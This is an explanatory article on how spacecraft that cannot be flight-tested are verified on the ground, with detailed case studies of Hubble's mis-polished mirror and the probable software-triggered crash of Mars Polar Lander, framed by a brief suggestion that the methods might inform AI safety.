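# How Spacecraft That Get Only One Attempt Are Verified Before Launch, and What This Suggests for AI

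## How a spacecraft is verified when it cannot be flown first

Verifying a spacecraft means showing that it meets its stated requirements. Engineers do most of this on the ground by testing hardware and software, doing calculations, and examining the finished spacecraft and its drawings. In other fields, engineers can usually finish verifying a product by using it, but many spacecraft, and nearly all that leave Earth orbit, have to work on the first attempt.

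An aircraft maker flies prototypes gently at first, then closer to their limits, and changes the design before any passengers board. A car maker drives prototypes for months on roads much like the ones its customers will use. The early calculations only have to be good enough to make the first test survivable, because engineers can find the remaining problems through testing.

A Mars lander cannot make a trial landing on Mars before its mission. Its builders usually make only one flight copy, the journey takes half a year or more, and the descent ends within minutes, before anyone on Earth could react to a signal from the lander. After launch, most spacecraft can still receive commands and new software but not new parts (the Hubble Space Telescope, which astronauts visited, is the famous exception). Engineers also cannot fully reproduce the landing conditions on Earth. Air pressure at the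 surface of Mars is less than one percent of Earth's, gravity is a little over a third of Earth's, and a lander arrives at several kilometres per second. Engineers can produce thin air in a chamber and fast flow around a small model in a wind tunnel, but no facility combines the two around a full-size lander or reduces gravity to the Martian level.

Engineers divide the claim "this will work" into pieces small enough to check. The European rules for doing so come from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint body of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry. Its guidelines describe planning verification from the mission down to its smallest items, and carrying it out from those items up (ECSS, 2010). Some people who work on AI safety now ask whether the same method could support AI systems whose first serious use also can't be rehearsed.

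### Two questions and four methods

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks the product against its written requirements, which NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* sums up as "Was the end product realized right?" Validation, summed up as "Was the right end product realized?", tests in realistic or simulated conditions, with typical users, whether the product does what the customer needs.

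European practice has no separate validation process for space products. Under ECSS's *Space engineering Verification* (2018), verification achieves validation as well, "provided adequate requirements are placed on the product". That proviso matters a great deal when there is only one flight, because a lander can meet its whole specification and still crash if no requirement covers the gust that tips it over.

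For verification proper, NASA recognises four methods. Test means operating an item under controlled conditions and measuring what it does. Suppose that a motor must open a hinge with torque to spare. Milne and Kaufman, in *General Environmental Verification Specification*, set out the rule that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was drafting for such mechanisms in the early 2000s:

torque margin = available torque ÷ (*a* × known resistance + *b* × variable resistance) − 1

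The known resistance comes from things like inertia, and the variable resistance comes from things like friction and stiff cables. The terms *a* and *b* are safety factors. The margin must be positive in the worst conditions. The factor *b* is 4 at the preliminary design review and drops to 2 by the qualification or acceptance test, when technicians should have measured the torques if possible. In effect, half of the early allowance for friction is there because no one has measured it yet.

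Analysis means verifying by calculation. For example, the same hinge needs lubricant for the whole mission, but lubricant evaporates. Milne and Kaufman explain that a life test usually cannot prove that enough will remain, so the Goddard draft called for a calculation showing an adequate supply with a margin greater than ten.

NASA's example of inspection is a requirement that a safety pin carry a red flag with "Remove Before Flight" in black letters, which someone can verify by looking at the flag. Its example of demonstration is a requirement that the pilot be able to reach every control, which a pilot can verify by going through flight tasks in a cockpit mock-up. Unlike a test, a demonstration doesn't involve gathering detailed data, so the mock-up exercise records only whether the pilot can reach each control.

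ECSS classifies the methods a little differently. It counts demonstration as a kind of test and adds review of design, which means using approved drawings and records to show beyond doubt that the product meets the requirement. It also ranks the methods by how much confidence they generally give, with test first, then analysis, review of design and inspection. A supplier who verifies a requirement only by analysis or review of design must assess what the mission would lose if the requirement were not met, and plan mitigation if the loss would be major. The stricter 2009 edition called for two independent analyses in such cases, using different models and from different suppliers, and required a test for every safety-critical function. ECSS dropped both rules from this standard in 2018, leaving more to each project's judgement.

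### From the part to the whole spacecraft

Milne and Kaufman list eight levels of assembly at Goddard, from the part (a resistor, a bolt, a valve stem) to the complete spacecraft. Four of them are enough to show why engineers work up through the levels one at a time.

A test on a part shows whether the material or device is sound, for instance whether a chip survives radiation. A unit is a working box, such as a battery, a gyroscope package or a receiver. A test on a unit also shows the quality of the workmanship, including the solder joints and the fit of the boards. It also shows how much heat builds up when parts share a closed box, since each part may have passed its own test alone on a bench with air around it.

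Some errors appear only when components are connected into a subsystem. A simple example is a reversed sign. A spacecraft holds its orientation by sensing a rotation and pushing against it, so if a sign is reversed anywhere between sensor and thruster, it pushes the wrong way and spins faster. Under ECSS's *Space engineering Testing* (2022), engineers run a polarity test along the whole chain from sensor to actuator. The error can come from the interface documents, the mounting of a sensor, the wiring, the software or the satellite's database, and every component can match its own drawing while the chain as a whole is reversed. ECSS notes that an inversion in the control loops of safe mode, the fallback state a satellite enters after a fault, can lead to the loss of the satellite.

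Some problems can be found only by testing the whole spacecraft, such as a transmitter that disturbs the spacecraft's own instruments or a unit that warms its neighbour more than the thermal engineers allowed for. An end-to-end test also includes the ground system. Operators send commands through the real chain, the spacecraft acts on them, and the data come back through processing to the people who will use them. NASA wants the last such test to be run, if possible, on the equipment that will fly, in its flight configuration.

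Engineers need to test a spacecraft's parts as well as the complete craft. Goddard's stated philosophy, "test as you fly", favors testing the complete craft, because it calls for ground tests that match the flight as closely as possible. But Milne and Kaufman point out that nobody can load every element of a complete spacecraft beyond what it will meet in flight. To overstress one bracket deep inside, technicians would have to shake the whole craft hard enough to break something else. The current edition of Goddard's guidelines (NASA, 2021) endorses testing the entire payload as realistically as possible, but accepts that some design and workmanship flaws appear only under stresses that engineers can produce at lower levels of assembly. Software is similar. NASA's software engineering handbook warns that defects deep in the code are hard to find at system level and easier to find in single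 units, and that exhaustive testing is infeasible for all but the most trivial systems.

The higher-level tests come last, which leaves them vulnerable to cuts. *Spacecraft Testing Programs* (Britton and Schaible, 2011), which drew on interviews with fourteen test engineers and managers from government and industry, found that testing is the activity most exposed to cuts because it falls at the end of development, when money and time are shortest. Britton and Schaible acknowledge that fourteen interviews are not a statistical sample, but the mechanism is plausible. Cutting the last tests is especially harmful because they reveal interactions between subsystems, and Britton and Schaible hold that analysis alone will not find all of those interactions.

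### What the ground simulations leave out

Most spacecraft face their heaviest mechanical loads during launch. To imitate these, technicians bolt the hardware to a shaker, which typically vibrates it along one axis at a time, and then expose it to intense sound. Goddard's minimum for the acoustic test in the early 2000s was 138 decibels. A rocket, however, shakes its cargo in every direction at once while it accelerates and the surrounding air thins. A shaker is also stiffer than a rocket, so it can force the spacecraft harder at its resonant frequencies than the launch would. Engineers therefore reduce the input at those frequencies, a practice called notching, which ECSS standards require the customer to approve. They have to calculate how much to reduce it, so even this physical test depends partly on calculation.

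For a thermal vacuum test, the team pumps the air out of a chamber, chills the walls, and heats the spacecraft with lamps or electric heaters in place of the Sun. The air has to be removed because it carries heat from warm places to cold ones, which hides temperature differences that will arise in space. The test is too short to reproduce all the temperature cycles of a mission. The Goddard programme that Milne and Kaufman describe put hardware through twelve hot-and-cold cycles, eight before assembly on the spacecraft and four after, while a satellite in low Earth orbit can pass in and out of the Earth's shadow about fifteen times a day. The test swings are meant to be wider than the ones in orbit, which helps, but substituting a few harsh cycles for many mild ones relies on assumptions about how materials wear that the test does not check. The chamber also does not remove gravity, so liquid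 in a heat pipe, a sealed tube that moves heat by evaporation and condensation, still runs downhill.

Engineers test mostly individual parts for radiation, not whole spacecraft. Laboratories expose chips to gamma rays to imitate the dose that builds up over years, and to beams of protons or heavier ions to imitate strikes by single particles. These tests deliver a mission's worth of radiation in hours or days, generally one kind at a time. Fast tests can underestimate the damage, because some transistor types degrade more when the same dose arrives slowly. A whole spacecraft does not fit in the beam, so engineers always calculate its dose from models of the radiation outside and the shielding in between.

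Weightlessness is harder to imitate than heat or noise. Drop towers and aircraft on parabolic flights provide it for only seconds. To test large hardware that has to unfold, engineers use gravity offloading. They hang the hardware from counterweighted cables, or float it on air bearings or under balloons, so that its motors carry little of its weight. The supports add mass and friction. They also hold the structure only at chosen points, so booms and cloth still sag between them.

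Gravity also complicates optical tests. A large mirror bends slightly under its own weight on Earth, so its makers must give it a shape that will be right only once it is weightless in space. They check that shape with an instrument that simulates starlight, so the check is only as accurate as the instrument.

Most of these simulations apply stresses one after another. ECSS bases the order on the sequence in which the hardware will meet the environments in flight and on the chance of catching defects early. Technicians run a short functional test before and after each block of environmental tests, and a full one at the beginning and end of the campaign. The results of the two full tests should agree within tolerance. This method is good for finding damage, but less reliable for finding a fault that appears only while cold, vibration and low pressure coincide. That is one reason ECSS also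 calls for equipment that operates during ascent or descent to be switched on and monitored during the environmental tests.

### Which copy takes the punishment

Testing hardware under harsher conditions than it will meet in flight shows that the design has margin, but it also wears the hardware out, so the standard practice is to build two copies. Engineers use one for qualification testing, which checks whether the design is good enough. They do this once per design, at levels harsher than anything they expect in the mission, and the test model normally never flies. Every flight unit goes through acceptance testing, which uses milder levels to reveal bad workmanship and flawed material. The tolerances for these tests often allow errors only in the harsher direction. Under the ECSS rules, for example, a hot test on a unit may run up to four kelvin hotter than specified, but no cooler.

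Projects that plan to launch only one spacecraft have difficulty funding a second for testing. This is the reason for the protoflight approach, in which the first flight model is also the qualification model. Technicians test it at the severe levels used for qualification, but for the shorter durations used for acceptance, and then it flies. NASA and ECSS describe this compromise in nearly the same terms, and it is the normal practice at Goddard. Protoflight testing still provides evidence that the design can withstand those levels, but it gives up most of the evidence about how long the design can do so. ECSS (2010) therefore calls for a separate life-test model when a protoflight mechanism has to go through many cycles.

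The European guidelines describe the alternative, a prototype approach with several dedicated models, for projects that take every affordable measure to reduce risk. Such projects have a new or complex design, special mission requirements, and no chance of recovery or repair after launch. A Mars lander fits that description very well, but its budget is a reason to build fewer models. Many projects compromise by building separate models for the structure, the heat flow or the electronics, plus one complete spacecraft.

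ECSS allows a project to skip qualification for an off-the-shelf product if the product is unmodified, its earlier tests were at least as severe as the new mission requires, and the same manufacturer makes it with the same tools and processes. If the design, material, supplier or environment changes, the project must do some or all of the qualification work again. ECSS also forbids using a product that qualified by similarity to an older one as the basis for another similarity claim. This rule seems particularly sensible because it stops a project from relying on a series of similar products of which only the oldest went through real qualification tests.

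### Carrying a claim beyond the test

Engineers still need a model to connect laboratory conditions with flight conditions. NASA defines a model as a mathematical representation of reality, and a simulation as the manipulation of a model.

To verify a spacecraft's thermal design, engineers generally start by predicting its temperatures from how much heat each part produces, absorbs, conducts and radiates. They build a physical thermal model, a representative structure with dummies in place of the real equipment, and let its temperatures settle in a chamber under controlled conditions. They compare the measured temperatures with the predicted ones and correct the figures they knew least well, such as how easily heat crosses a bolted joint. Then they run the corrected calculation for flight conditions that no chamber can reproduce. The resulting prediction rests on the measurements and on the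 assumption that every effect that matters in flight also appeared in the chamber.

A thermal model can match a test measurement exactly and still be wrong about other conditions. In an invented example, a box that gives off 50 watts settles at 300 kelvin in a chamber whose walls and mounting plate are at 250 kelvin. One model assumes that all the heat leaves by conduction through the mount, in proportion to the temperature difference, at one watt per kelvin. Another assumes that it all leaves by radiation, in proportion to the difference between the fourth powers of the temperatures. Each model has one adjustable number, which can be set to match the measurement exactly. If the surroundings then fall to 100 kelvin, the conduction model predicts that the box will settle at 150 kelvin (−123 °C), while the radiation model predicts about 256 kelvin (−17 °C). Most electronics would be at serious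 risk of failure at the lower temperature but would work normally at the higher one.

A second run with colder walls would expose the wrong model, which is why thermal engineers measure at several steady conditions. But more runs cannot reveal an effect that is missing from all of them. If a hinge has only moved under gravity, engineers cannot learn from the data how its loose parts settle without gravity, however closely the model fits.

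How far engineers will trust a checked model depends on what it describes. According to Milne and Kaufman, Goddard could accept analysis in place of a strength test for a metal structure if the model had matched earlier tests, engineers understood how the load travels through the structure, and they had previous experience to draw on. For composites, beryllium and glued joints, Goddard required loading the actual hardware, or a representative sample when that was not feasible. The strength of metal is predictable, but the strength of a glued joint depends heavily on how well someone glued it, which equations cannot determine.

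The European guidelines are similarly cautious. They say analysts should check the model against laboratory or flight data as far as possible, state every assumption and boundary condition, specify the range within which the results hold, and cover the worst case as well as the expected one. When testing the whole spacecraft is impractical or too expensive, ECSS lets a project test at a lower level and complete the verification by analysis. One-shot missions rely on this permission. Some requirements can't be verified even this way, and the 2018 standard leaves them to be verified in flight, but says they should be kept to a minimum. ECSS also advises suppliers to update their models with flight data. These updates can still change how operators run a satellite that has years of service ahead, but for a lander they come too late to help any mission but the next.

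## Hubble: a mirror polished to match a faulty test instrument

The Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror had the wrong shape, even though it exceeded the contract's requirements on its final test. The instrument that guided the polishing had a misplaced lens, and the opticians used the same instrument to check the finished mirror.

The shuttle Discovery carried Hubble into orbit on 24 April 1990. Two months later the project manager announced that its optics had a major flaw. NASA appointed a six-member board, led by Lew Allen, the director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to investigate, and published its findings that November. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces the fault to the Perkin-Elmer Corporation, the Connecticut company that made the mirror.

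### How a null corrector works

A spherical mirror is easy to test. If an optician puts a point of light at its centre of curvature, which is equally far from every part of the surface, every ray meets the glass at a right angle and returns the way it came. An interferometer combines the returning light with a reference beam to produce bright and dark stripes called fringes. With a slight tilt between the beams, a perfect sphere gives straight, evenly spaced fringes, and a bump or hollow in the surface bends them. A shift of one whole fringe means the surface is off by half a wavelength, which is about 316 nanometres for the 632.8-nanometre red laser light that Perkin-Elmer used.

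Unfortunately, spherical mirrors make poor images, because light from the rim and light from the centre come to a focus at different distances. This fault is called spherical aberration. To avoid it, Hubble's designers made the 2.4-metre main mirror a hyperboloid, which flattens slightly towards the rim. The depth *z* of such a mirror at a distance *r* from its centre is approximately

*z* = *r*² ÷ 2*R* + (1 + *K*) × *r*⁴ ÷ 8*R*³

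Here *R* is the radius of curvature at the centre, 11.04 metres for Hubble, and *K* is the conic constant, which is 0 for a sphere and was −1.0023 in Hubble's design. At the rim, the formula gives a difference of about 0.19 millimetres between Hubble's mirror and a sphere. That is small compared with the mirror's total depth of 65 millimetres, but it is about 600 half-wavelengths of the test light. If an optician tested a perfect Hubble mirror as though it were a sphere, the fringes would be too bent and crowded to be of much use.

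A null corrector, a set of lenses or mirrors placed between the light source and the mirror under test, removes this difference. Su explains in *How Hubble Space Telescope failed* that the corrector reshapes the spherical wave so that the wave meets the intended surface at right angles everywhere and returns along its own path. The wave becomes spherical again as it passes back through the corrector. A correct hyperboloid therefore looks like a sphere to the optician, and any remaining bend in the fringes shows where the glass departs from the design.

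Perkin-Elmer polished the mirror in cycles. A computer-controlled polisher wore away small amounts of glass while the mirror lay on a bed of supports that imitated weightlessness. The team then rolled the mirror on rails into a test stand, with the null corrector high above it, photographed the fringes, turned the photographs into a contour map of the errors, and polished again. According to NASA's *Not Yet Imagined* (2023), a history of Hubble's operations, they tested in the middle of the night, when no large trucks were passing, with the air conditioning off, and had the speed bumps outside the building removed. But each cycle brought the mirror closer to the shape that gave straight fringes, which would be the wrong shape if the corrector was wrong.

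### Where the 1.3 millimetres came from

Earlier telescope makers had used refractive null correctors, built only from lenses. These are hard to verify, so Perkin-Elmer designed a reflective one with two spherical mirrors and a small field lens. Its engineers could measure each piece and the distances between them, which had to be correct to 10 micrometres, and then calculate the template. This approach impressed NASA and helped the company win the contract. Perkin-Elmer planned to certify the corrector with great care and to do no independent test of the mirror.

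In 1990 the Allen board found the corrector still in the test tower, essentially as Perkin-Elmer had left it. Investigators measured the gap between the field lens and the lower mirror, first optically and then mechanically, and found it about 1.3 millimetres too long, 130 times the allowed error. They were much less sure how this had happened, because the records were missing, but they found a likely explanation and reproduced it in the laboratory.

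To set the gap, technicians used a metering rod about 58 centimetres long, made of Invar, an alloy that hardly expands with heat. They located one end of the rod by bouncing a focused beam of light off it, and brought the lens up to the other end. A cap with a small hole covered the first end to keep the beam centred on the rod. The cap had a non-reflecting coating, but some had broken away beside the hole. The beam apparently bounced off this bare patch instead of the end of the rod, 1.3 millimetres away in height. When investigators tried the procedure with the original equipment, they found this mistake "quite easy, even probable".

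The technicians got a warning when the adjusting screws ran out of travel before the lens reached the position that the rod indicated. According to NASA's history, they flattened three household washers and put them inside the instrument to gain the extra room, without calling the machine shop or the corrector's designer. The one NASA inspector who knew of the change accepted Perkin-Elmer's assurances that it would not matter. The board thought that the spacers should have led to a formal review of why they were needed. A NASA representative remembered approving such a review, but the board could find no record of it.

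A second measurement would probably have exposed the mistake, and easy remeasurement was one of the main attractions of the reflective design. Engineers had been able to remeasure the spacing in a smaller corrector, built by Perkin-Elmer for a 1.5-metre demonstration mirror. Hubble's mirror needed wider spacing and therefore a longer rod, which Perkin-Elmer made in one piece. The one-piece rod did not fit into the assembled corrector, as a two-piece rod would have, so nobody measured the spacing again.

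In the final test, in February 1982, the mirror matched its template to within 0.014 wave rms (root mean square, a kind of average), or about 9 nanometres, which was an excellent result. *Test And Evaluation Of The Hubble Space Telescope 2.4-meter Primary Mirror* (Montagnino, 1986) still reported an error of about that size four years before launch. The true error was about 0.4 wave rms at 632.8 nanometres, nearly thirty times larger. The board estimated the actual conic constant at −1.0132, which by the formula above makes the rim about 2 micrometres too flat.

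As a result, the telescope spread starlight too widely. The specification called for 70 percent of a star's light to fall within a radius of 0.1 arcsecond (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In orbit, that much light was spread over a radius of 0.7 arcsecond, a circle with 49 times the area. Perkin-Elmer had verified that the mirror matched the corrector, which nobody had validated.

### Readings that Perkin-Elmer explained away

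Two other instruments at Perkin-Elmer showed the error before the mirror had its reflective coating. One was the inverse null corrector, a small unit that imitated the reflection from a perfect main mirror. Technicians swung it under the reflective corrector at the start and end of each test session to check the alignment. Its fringes should have been straight, but every time they were curved in the pattern of spherical aberration, and no realignment removed the curve. The division doing the work attributed this to spacing errors in the inverse corrector's lenses.

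The other was the refractive null corrector that Perkin-Elmer had used for the early, rough shaping of the mirror. In May 1981 the team brought it back to measure the curvature at the centre of the mirror, which the reflective corrector could not measure because its mirrors had holes in the middle. The photographs showed curved fringes across the rest of the surface, but the team needed only the innermost fringes, and nobody interpreted the others. When analysts did so in 1990, they calculated an error of 0.4 wave rms, which agreed well with the error found in orbit.

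Perkin-Elmer dismissed both readings on the grounds that only the reflective corrector could measure to the required accuracy of about 0.01 wave. That would have been fair if the dispute had been about hundredths of a wave, but the mirror was wrong by 0.4 wave. The board calculated that the inverse corrector was accurate to 0.14 wave and the refractive one to 0.02. Even the inverse corrector, which was too inaccurate to distinguish an excellent mirror from a good one, could detect an error that large.

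The engineers' suspicions had some basis. The inverse corrector did contain a small design error, which investigators discovered only in 1990, and opticians knew that refractive correctors were hard to certify. Either reading alone might have come from an error in the instrument, but it is much less likely that two instruments of different design would both, by coincidence, show enough spherical aberration to matter. Optical consultants whom NASA hired for the investigation concluded that a proper cross-check would have shown "discrepancies too large to ignore".

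There was also little documentation to support the trust in the reflective corrector. Rodney, a member of the Allen board and NASA's head of safety and quality, examined the quality records in *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*. Company inspectors had witnessed the final assembly of the refractive corrector, which the engineers distrusted. Rodney found no evidence that any inspector had watched the final assembly of the reflective one, and no document certifying it by measurement. The polishing team asked several times for it to be recertified. According to NASA's history, this never happened, but the agency's inspector general found a Perkin-Elmer document stating that it had.

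### Kodak's mirror

NASA considered the main mirror so challenging that it had Perkin-Elmer pay a competitor, Eastman Kodak, to make a backup with more traditional polishing methods. Kodak tested its mirror with two null correctors, one refractive and one reflective. The reflective one had a completely different design from Perkin-Elmer's. Kodak's mirror matched both to better than 0.014 wave rms, and the board had "every reason to believe" that its shape was correct.

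Perkin-Elmer's mirror had also matched its template to better than 0.014 wave, so a close match to one template is little proof that a mirror is the right shape. The evidence for Kodak's mirror is much stronger because two differently built templates agreed on it. A misplaced lens in one would have made their results visibly disagree, unless the other had a fault with the same effect.

NASA could therefore have checked Perkin-Elmer's work, either by testing the flight mirror with Kodak's corrector or by testing Kodak's mirror with Perkin-Elmer's corrector. Perkin-Elmer's managers rejected a proposal to use the Kodak instrument. The two companies were rivals and shared little technical experience, beyond Perkin-Elmer's formal approval of Kodak's methods. At the end of 1980, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the project, stopped work on Kodak's backup mirror to save money,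 according to *The Hubble Space Telescope*, a chapter in Marshall's official history. SpaceNews reported that the backup then sat in its shipping crate in Danbury until investigators used it to help find out what had gone wrong with the flight mirror.

### Would a cruder test have been enough?

The most direct check would have been an end-to-end test of the assembled telescope. This test usually places a light source at the focus, so that the telescope sends out a parallel beam, and uses a flat mirror to reflect the beam back through the telescope. The flat mirror has to be extremely accurate, and as wide as the main mirror to cover the whole aperture. Testing the flat all at once would have required a spherical mirror about 15 percent larger still, so the project might have had to make two more mirrors at least as big as Hubble's own. The board accepted that such a test would have cost about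 as much as the telescope assembly itself.

NASA may have had a cheaper way to test Hubble. Reason's *Space* relayed an *Aviation Week* report that the Air Force had offered NASA its facilities for testing spy satellites, and that NASA declined because its people would have needed top-secret clearances. This account is second-hand, and the board's findings do not mention such an offer.

The board held that "a much less severe test" of Hubble's two mirrors together could have caught an error of this size, though it added that this was clear "in hindsight". At the time, engineers believed that once each mirror had beaten its specifications individually, only an equally accurate test of the pair would be useful.

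Perkin-Elmer ran a small end-to-end test on the assembled telescope, through an aperture about 0.3 metres wide, to check that it focused in the right place. Nobody used the results to check the mirror's shape. The engineers apparently thought the test covered too little of the mirror to be reliable, and the telescope lay on its side, so gravity distorted it noticeably. Both difficulties were real. A small patch of a mirror with spherical aberration can focus well by itself, and the fault becomes obvious only when patches at different distances from the centre focus in different places. The board said only that careful analysis of the data "might have revealed the problem".

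The case for a crude test does not rest only on hindsight, because Rodney found that an internal Perkin-Elmer review in 1981, led by the assistant programme director, recommended checking the mirror's shape by another method. One suggestion was a Hartmann test, in which light passes through a mask full of holes and the optician records where each small beam lands. The reviewers wrote that the purpose was to uncover "some gross error such as an incorrect null corrector". They also proposed looking for gross errors in the assembled telescope with a simple test using a flat mirror about 12 inches (0.3 metres) across. Rodney found no record of how the company dealt with these recommendations. The Hartmann test looks like the better idea, since it could have covered the whole mirror without large new optics.

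Marshall's history shows that the lack of a full test had worried NASA even earlier. When the agency chose a contractor in 1977, its evaluators noted that Kodak planned an end-to-end ground test and Perkin-Elmer did not. They preferred Perkin-Elmer mainly for its design of the sensors that would keep the telescope pointed at its targets. Its bid of $70 million was also $35.5 million below Kodak's.

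Plans for servicing may have made the risk seem smaller. Tatarewicz, in *The Hubble Space Telescope Servicing Mission*, writes that NASA expected to relax expensive design work and testing somewhat because shuttle crews would visit regularly. But astronauts had no practical way to replace the main mirror, so the 1993 repair used corrective optics to compensate for its flaw.

### Why nobody stopped it

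A worn cap and a misplaced lens gave the mirror the wrong shape, but the board looked to Perkin-Elmer's organisation to explain why the error went uncorrected despite more than a year of contrary readings. The company's best optical scientists had designed the mirror and the test instruments, while a separate Optical Operations Division made the mirror in what the board called a "closed-door" environment. Some of the division's staff were deeply concerned about the conflicting data and told the head of metrology (the measurement group) and the division manager, but the concerns went no further. The designer of the reflective and inverse correctors told the board that he had never been in the tower to see them in use.

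Perkin-Elmer's engineering managers, with Marshall's agreement, kept quality inspectors out of the room where metrology engineers assembled the reflective corrector. During tests of the mirror, the company's inspector was not allowed on the top platform, and his main job was to make sure nobody dropped a loose object on the glass. NASA had one quality representative for two sites that worked around the clock, and he had no training in optics. Because Perkin-Elmer classed the corrector as ordinary test equipment, it did not get the documentation and review that flight hardware received.

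Perkin-Elmer also built spy satellites, and accounts differ on how much military secrecy was to blame. NASA's histories cite Pentagon pressure as one reason so few NASA staff were at the plant. The Allen board found that Marshall had negotiated an end to the early limits, that the military work did not prevent proper inspection, and that the restrictions that mattered were Perkin-Elmer's own.

More reviewers would not necessarily have helped. According to Rodney, Marshall engineers independently assessed a set of fringe photographs midway through the polishing, and their results appeared to confirm Perkin-Elmer's methods. If the photographs came from the reflective corrector, the engineers could hardly have reached a different result, because the corrector's output did not show its own error. The project lacked an outside expert who saw the readings from all the instruments together.

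Meanwhile, the estimated cost of Perkin-Elmer's contract had risen several-fold, the pointing sensors were not working properly, and NASA faced the possible cancellation of the programme. The first phase of work on the mirror took 86 weeks instead of the planned 50. When the polishing ended, the company abandoned the final review of the data and reassigned the team to save money. Marshall also tended to treat problems that surfaced at reviews as signs of bad management, which probably discouraged people from raising them. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Builder to Share Blame in Final Report on Hubble Flaws* quoted the view of John Mangus, an optics specialist on the board, that the flaw came partly from the same management climate as the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, with engineers discouraged from taking problems to their superiors.

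The board warned that its judgements benefited from hindsight, and that it was difficult "to consider fairly the pressures of the time". This caution applies most to the discounted readings. A project of this size presumably produces many odd measurements that turn out to be harmless, and the curved fringes are much easier to interpret for someone who knows that the mirror was wrong. The decision to rely on one instrument is harder to excuse. Perkin-Elmer stated that plan in its proposal, and NASA accepted it years before there were any readings. Members of the company's own technical advisory group also knew that spherical aberration had been a common problem in earlier telescopes of the same design.

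## Mars Polar Lander: a landing sequence tested in pieces that did not match flight

Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in December 1999 because its software recorded the jolt of its legs opening as contact with the ground. Engineers had seen that jolt in a leg test two and a half years earlier, and others had tested the software, but nobody tested the legs and software together with working sensors before launch.

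The lander left Florida on 3 January 1999 and reached Mars on 3 December, aimed at the edge of the south polar region. Shortly before entry it turned to face the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth, and contact ended as planned. It should have begun transmitting from the surface 36 minutes later, but nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board under John Casani. The board's findings appear in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

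### How a jolt could switch off the engines

The lander descended behind a heat shield, then under a parachute, and finally on twelve small rocket engines. About 1,500 metres up, while still under the parachute, it swung out three legs. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to signal when its foot touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or they might tip the lander over, so the software was designed to shut them off as soon as any one leg registered contact.

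The sensors also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs sprang open. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and marked a leg as having touched down after two positive readings in a row. A false signal would always trigger this if it lasted 20 milliseconds or more, and never if it lasted less than 10. For a signal of *t* milliseconds between those limits, the probability is (*t* − 10) ÷ 10 if the readings fall at random, which is 60 percent for a 16-millisecond signal.

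The software could not cut the engines until the radar showed a height of 40 metres. It then checked the sensors and ignored any that still read "touchdown", on the assumption that they were stuck. But the false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed the check. The marker was still set because no instruction had cleared it. According to JPL's reconstruction of the logic, the software would have shut down the engines immediately. The lander, already descending at about 13 metres per second, would have fallen the last 40 metres in a little over two seconds and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

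Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which built the lander, had tested the software with a permanently stuck sensor, and it handled that case correctly. The danger came from a sensor that misfired and then recovered. Programmers working on the next lander, planned for 2001, fixed the fault by adding one line of code that cleared the marker before the software examined each new pair of readings.

### A requirement that lost its last sentence

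The project had a rule meant to prevent this. The system requirements called for reading the sensors 100 times a second. The readings were to start before the lander entered the atmosphere, because sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on other missions. The requirements also specified that use of the data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height the project later raised to 40 metres. When engineers transferred these requirements to the software specification, they left out the sentence restricting use of the data.

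Unit tests at Lockheed Martin checked the software against its written specification, so no test checked whether early readings could have a later effect. The missing sentence was also weak, because it was meant to guard against failed sensors and brief false signals but mentioned neither. A programmer could easily have read it as a ban on stopping the engines above 40 metres, which the software obeyed. The board thought that an explicit requirement to withstand false signals during leg deployment would have led to a unit test that caught the fault.

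### Why the tests missed it

On 16 June 1997, engineers deployed a leg as a component test and recorded the false signal. Two weeks later, colleagues formally reviewed the touchdown code. The engineer responsible for the sensors was absent, and nobody mentioned the signal. The board suspected that the mechanical team had not passed on its results in time. It added that a systems engineer who did hear of them might have assumed that the 40-metre rule solved the problem.

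The best chance to find the fault came on 4 June 1998, when the team deployed the legs on the lander itself with the touchdown software running. The software registered nothing, even when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, because an error in a drawing had led to the sensors being wired incorrectly. After the technicians rewired them and pushed on the footpads again, the software detected a touchdown, but they did not repeat the leg deployment. Pushing on the footpads tested the wiring but could not reproduce a signal caused by the legs springing open. The board said only that a repeat "might have detected" the fault. That caution seems fair, since a wrongly set marker has no visible effect until the software receives the 40-metre signal.

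JPL had another chance to find the problem during the flight. After a navigation error destroyed the lander's sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior specialists to look for anything that could ruin the landing. Their fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, included a premature touchdown signal, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing left them with no concerns about it.

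An engineer eventually found the fault by accident while testing the 2001 lander. He pressed a button that simulated touchdown, realised he had pressed it too early, and let go. To his surprise, the software later commanded the engines to stop too soon.

### A probable cause

The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody observed the engines stopping. NASA had asked the project to land on Mars for about half the cost of the 1997 Mars Pathfinder lander, and the project spent nothing on equipment that did not directly contribute to a safe landing. The board considered the lack of descent data defensible for the project but "indefensible" for the wider Mars programme, because the loss gave the builders of later landers no clues.

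The evidence for a premature shutdown is strong. In tests of the lander's own legs and of an engineering model, the false signals averaged between 5 and 33 milliseconds, and most of the deployments would have caused a shutdown. The engineering model had been through many tests and might no longer have represented flight hardware, so investigators also deployed the 2001 lander's three legs twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The longest signals in the two runs were 26.5 and 25 milliseconds, long enough to set a marker regardless of timing. If Mars Polar Lander was still working properly at 40 metres, it very probably shut down its engines there.

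But the lander may not have got that far. The board listed six other failures it could not exclude, including loss of control during the powered descent and a hole in the heat shield from a micrometeoroid. It also judged that the project had adequately verified only two of the seven functions needed for the powered descent. The project had relied on models it had not thoroughly validated, such as one of how pulsing the engines on and off would affect control. The lander could therefore have had a second fatal fault that nobody has identified.

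### Deep Space 2

The two small Deep Space 2 probes travelled to Mars on the same spacecraft and also disappeared. They had no parachutes or braking engines, so only atmospheric drag would slow them before they hit the ground at about 200 metres per second. Each would then split in two, with the rear part and its radio staying at the surface while the front part, connected by a cable, went up to a metre into the soil. The designers expected shocks of about 30,000 times Earth's gravity in the front part and 60,000 in the rear.

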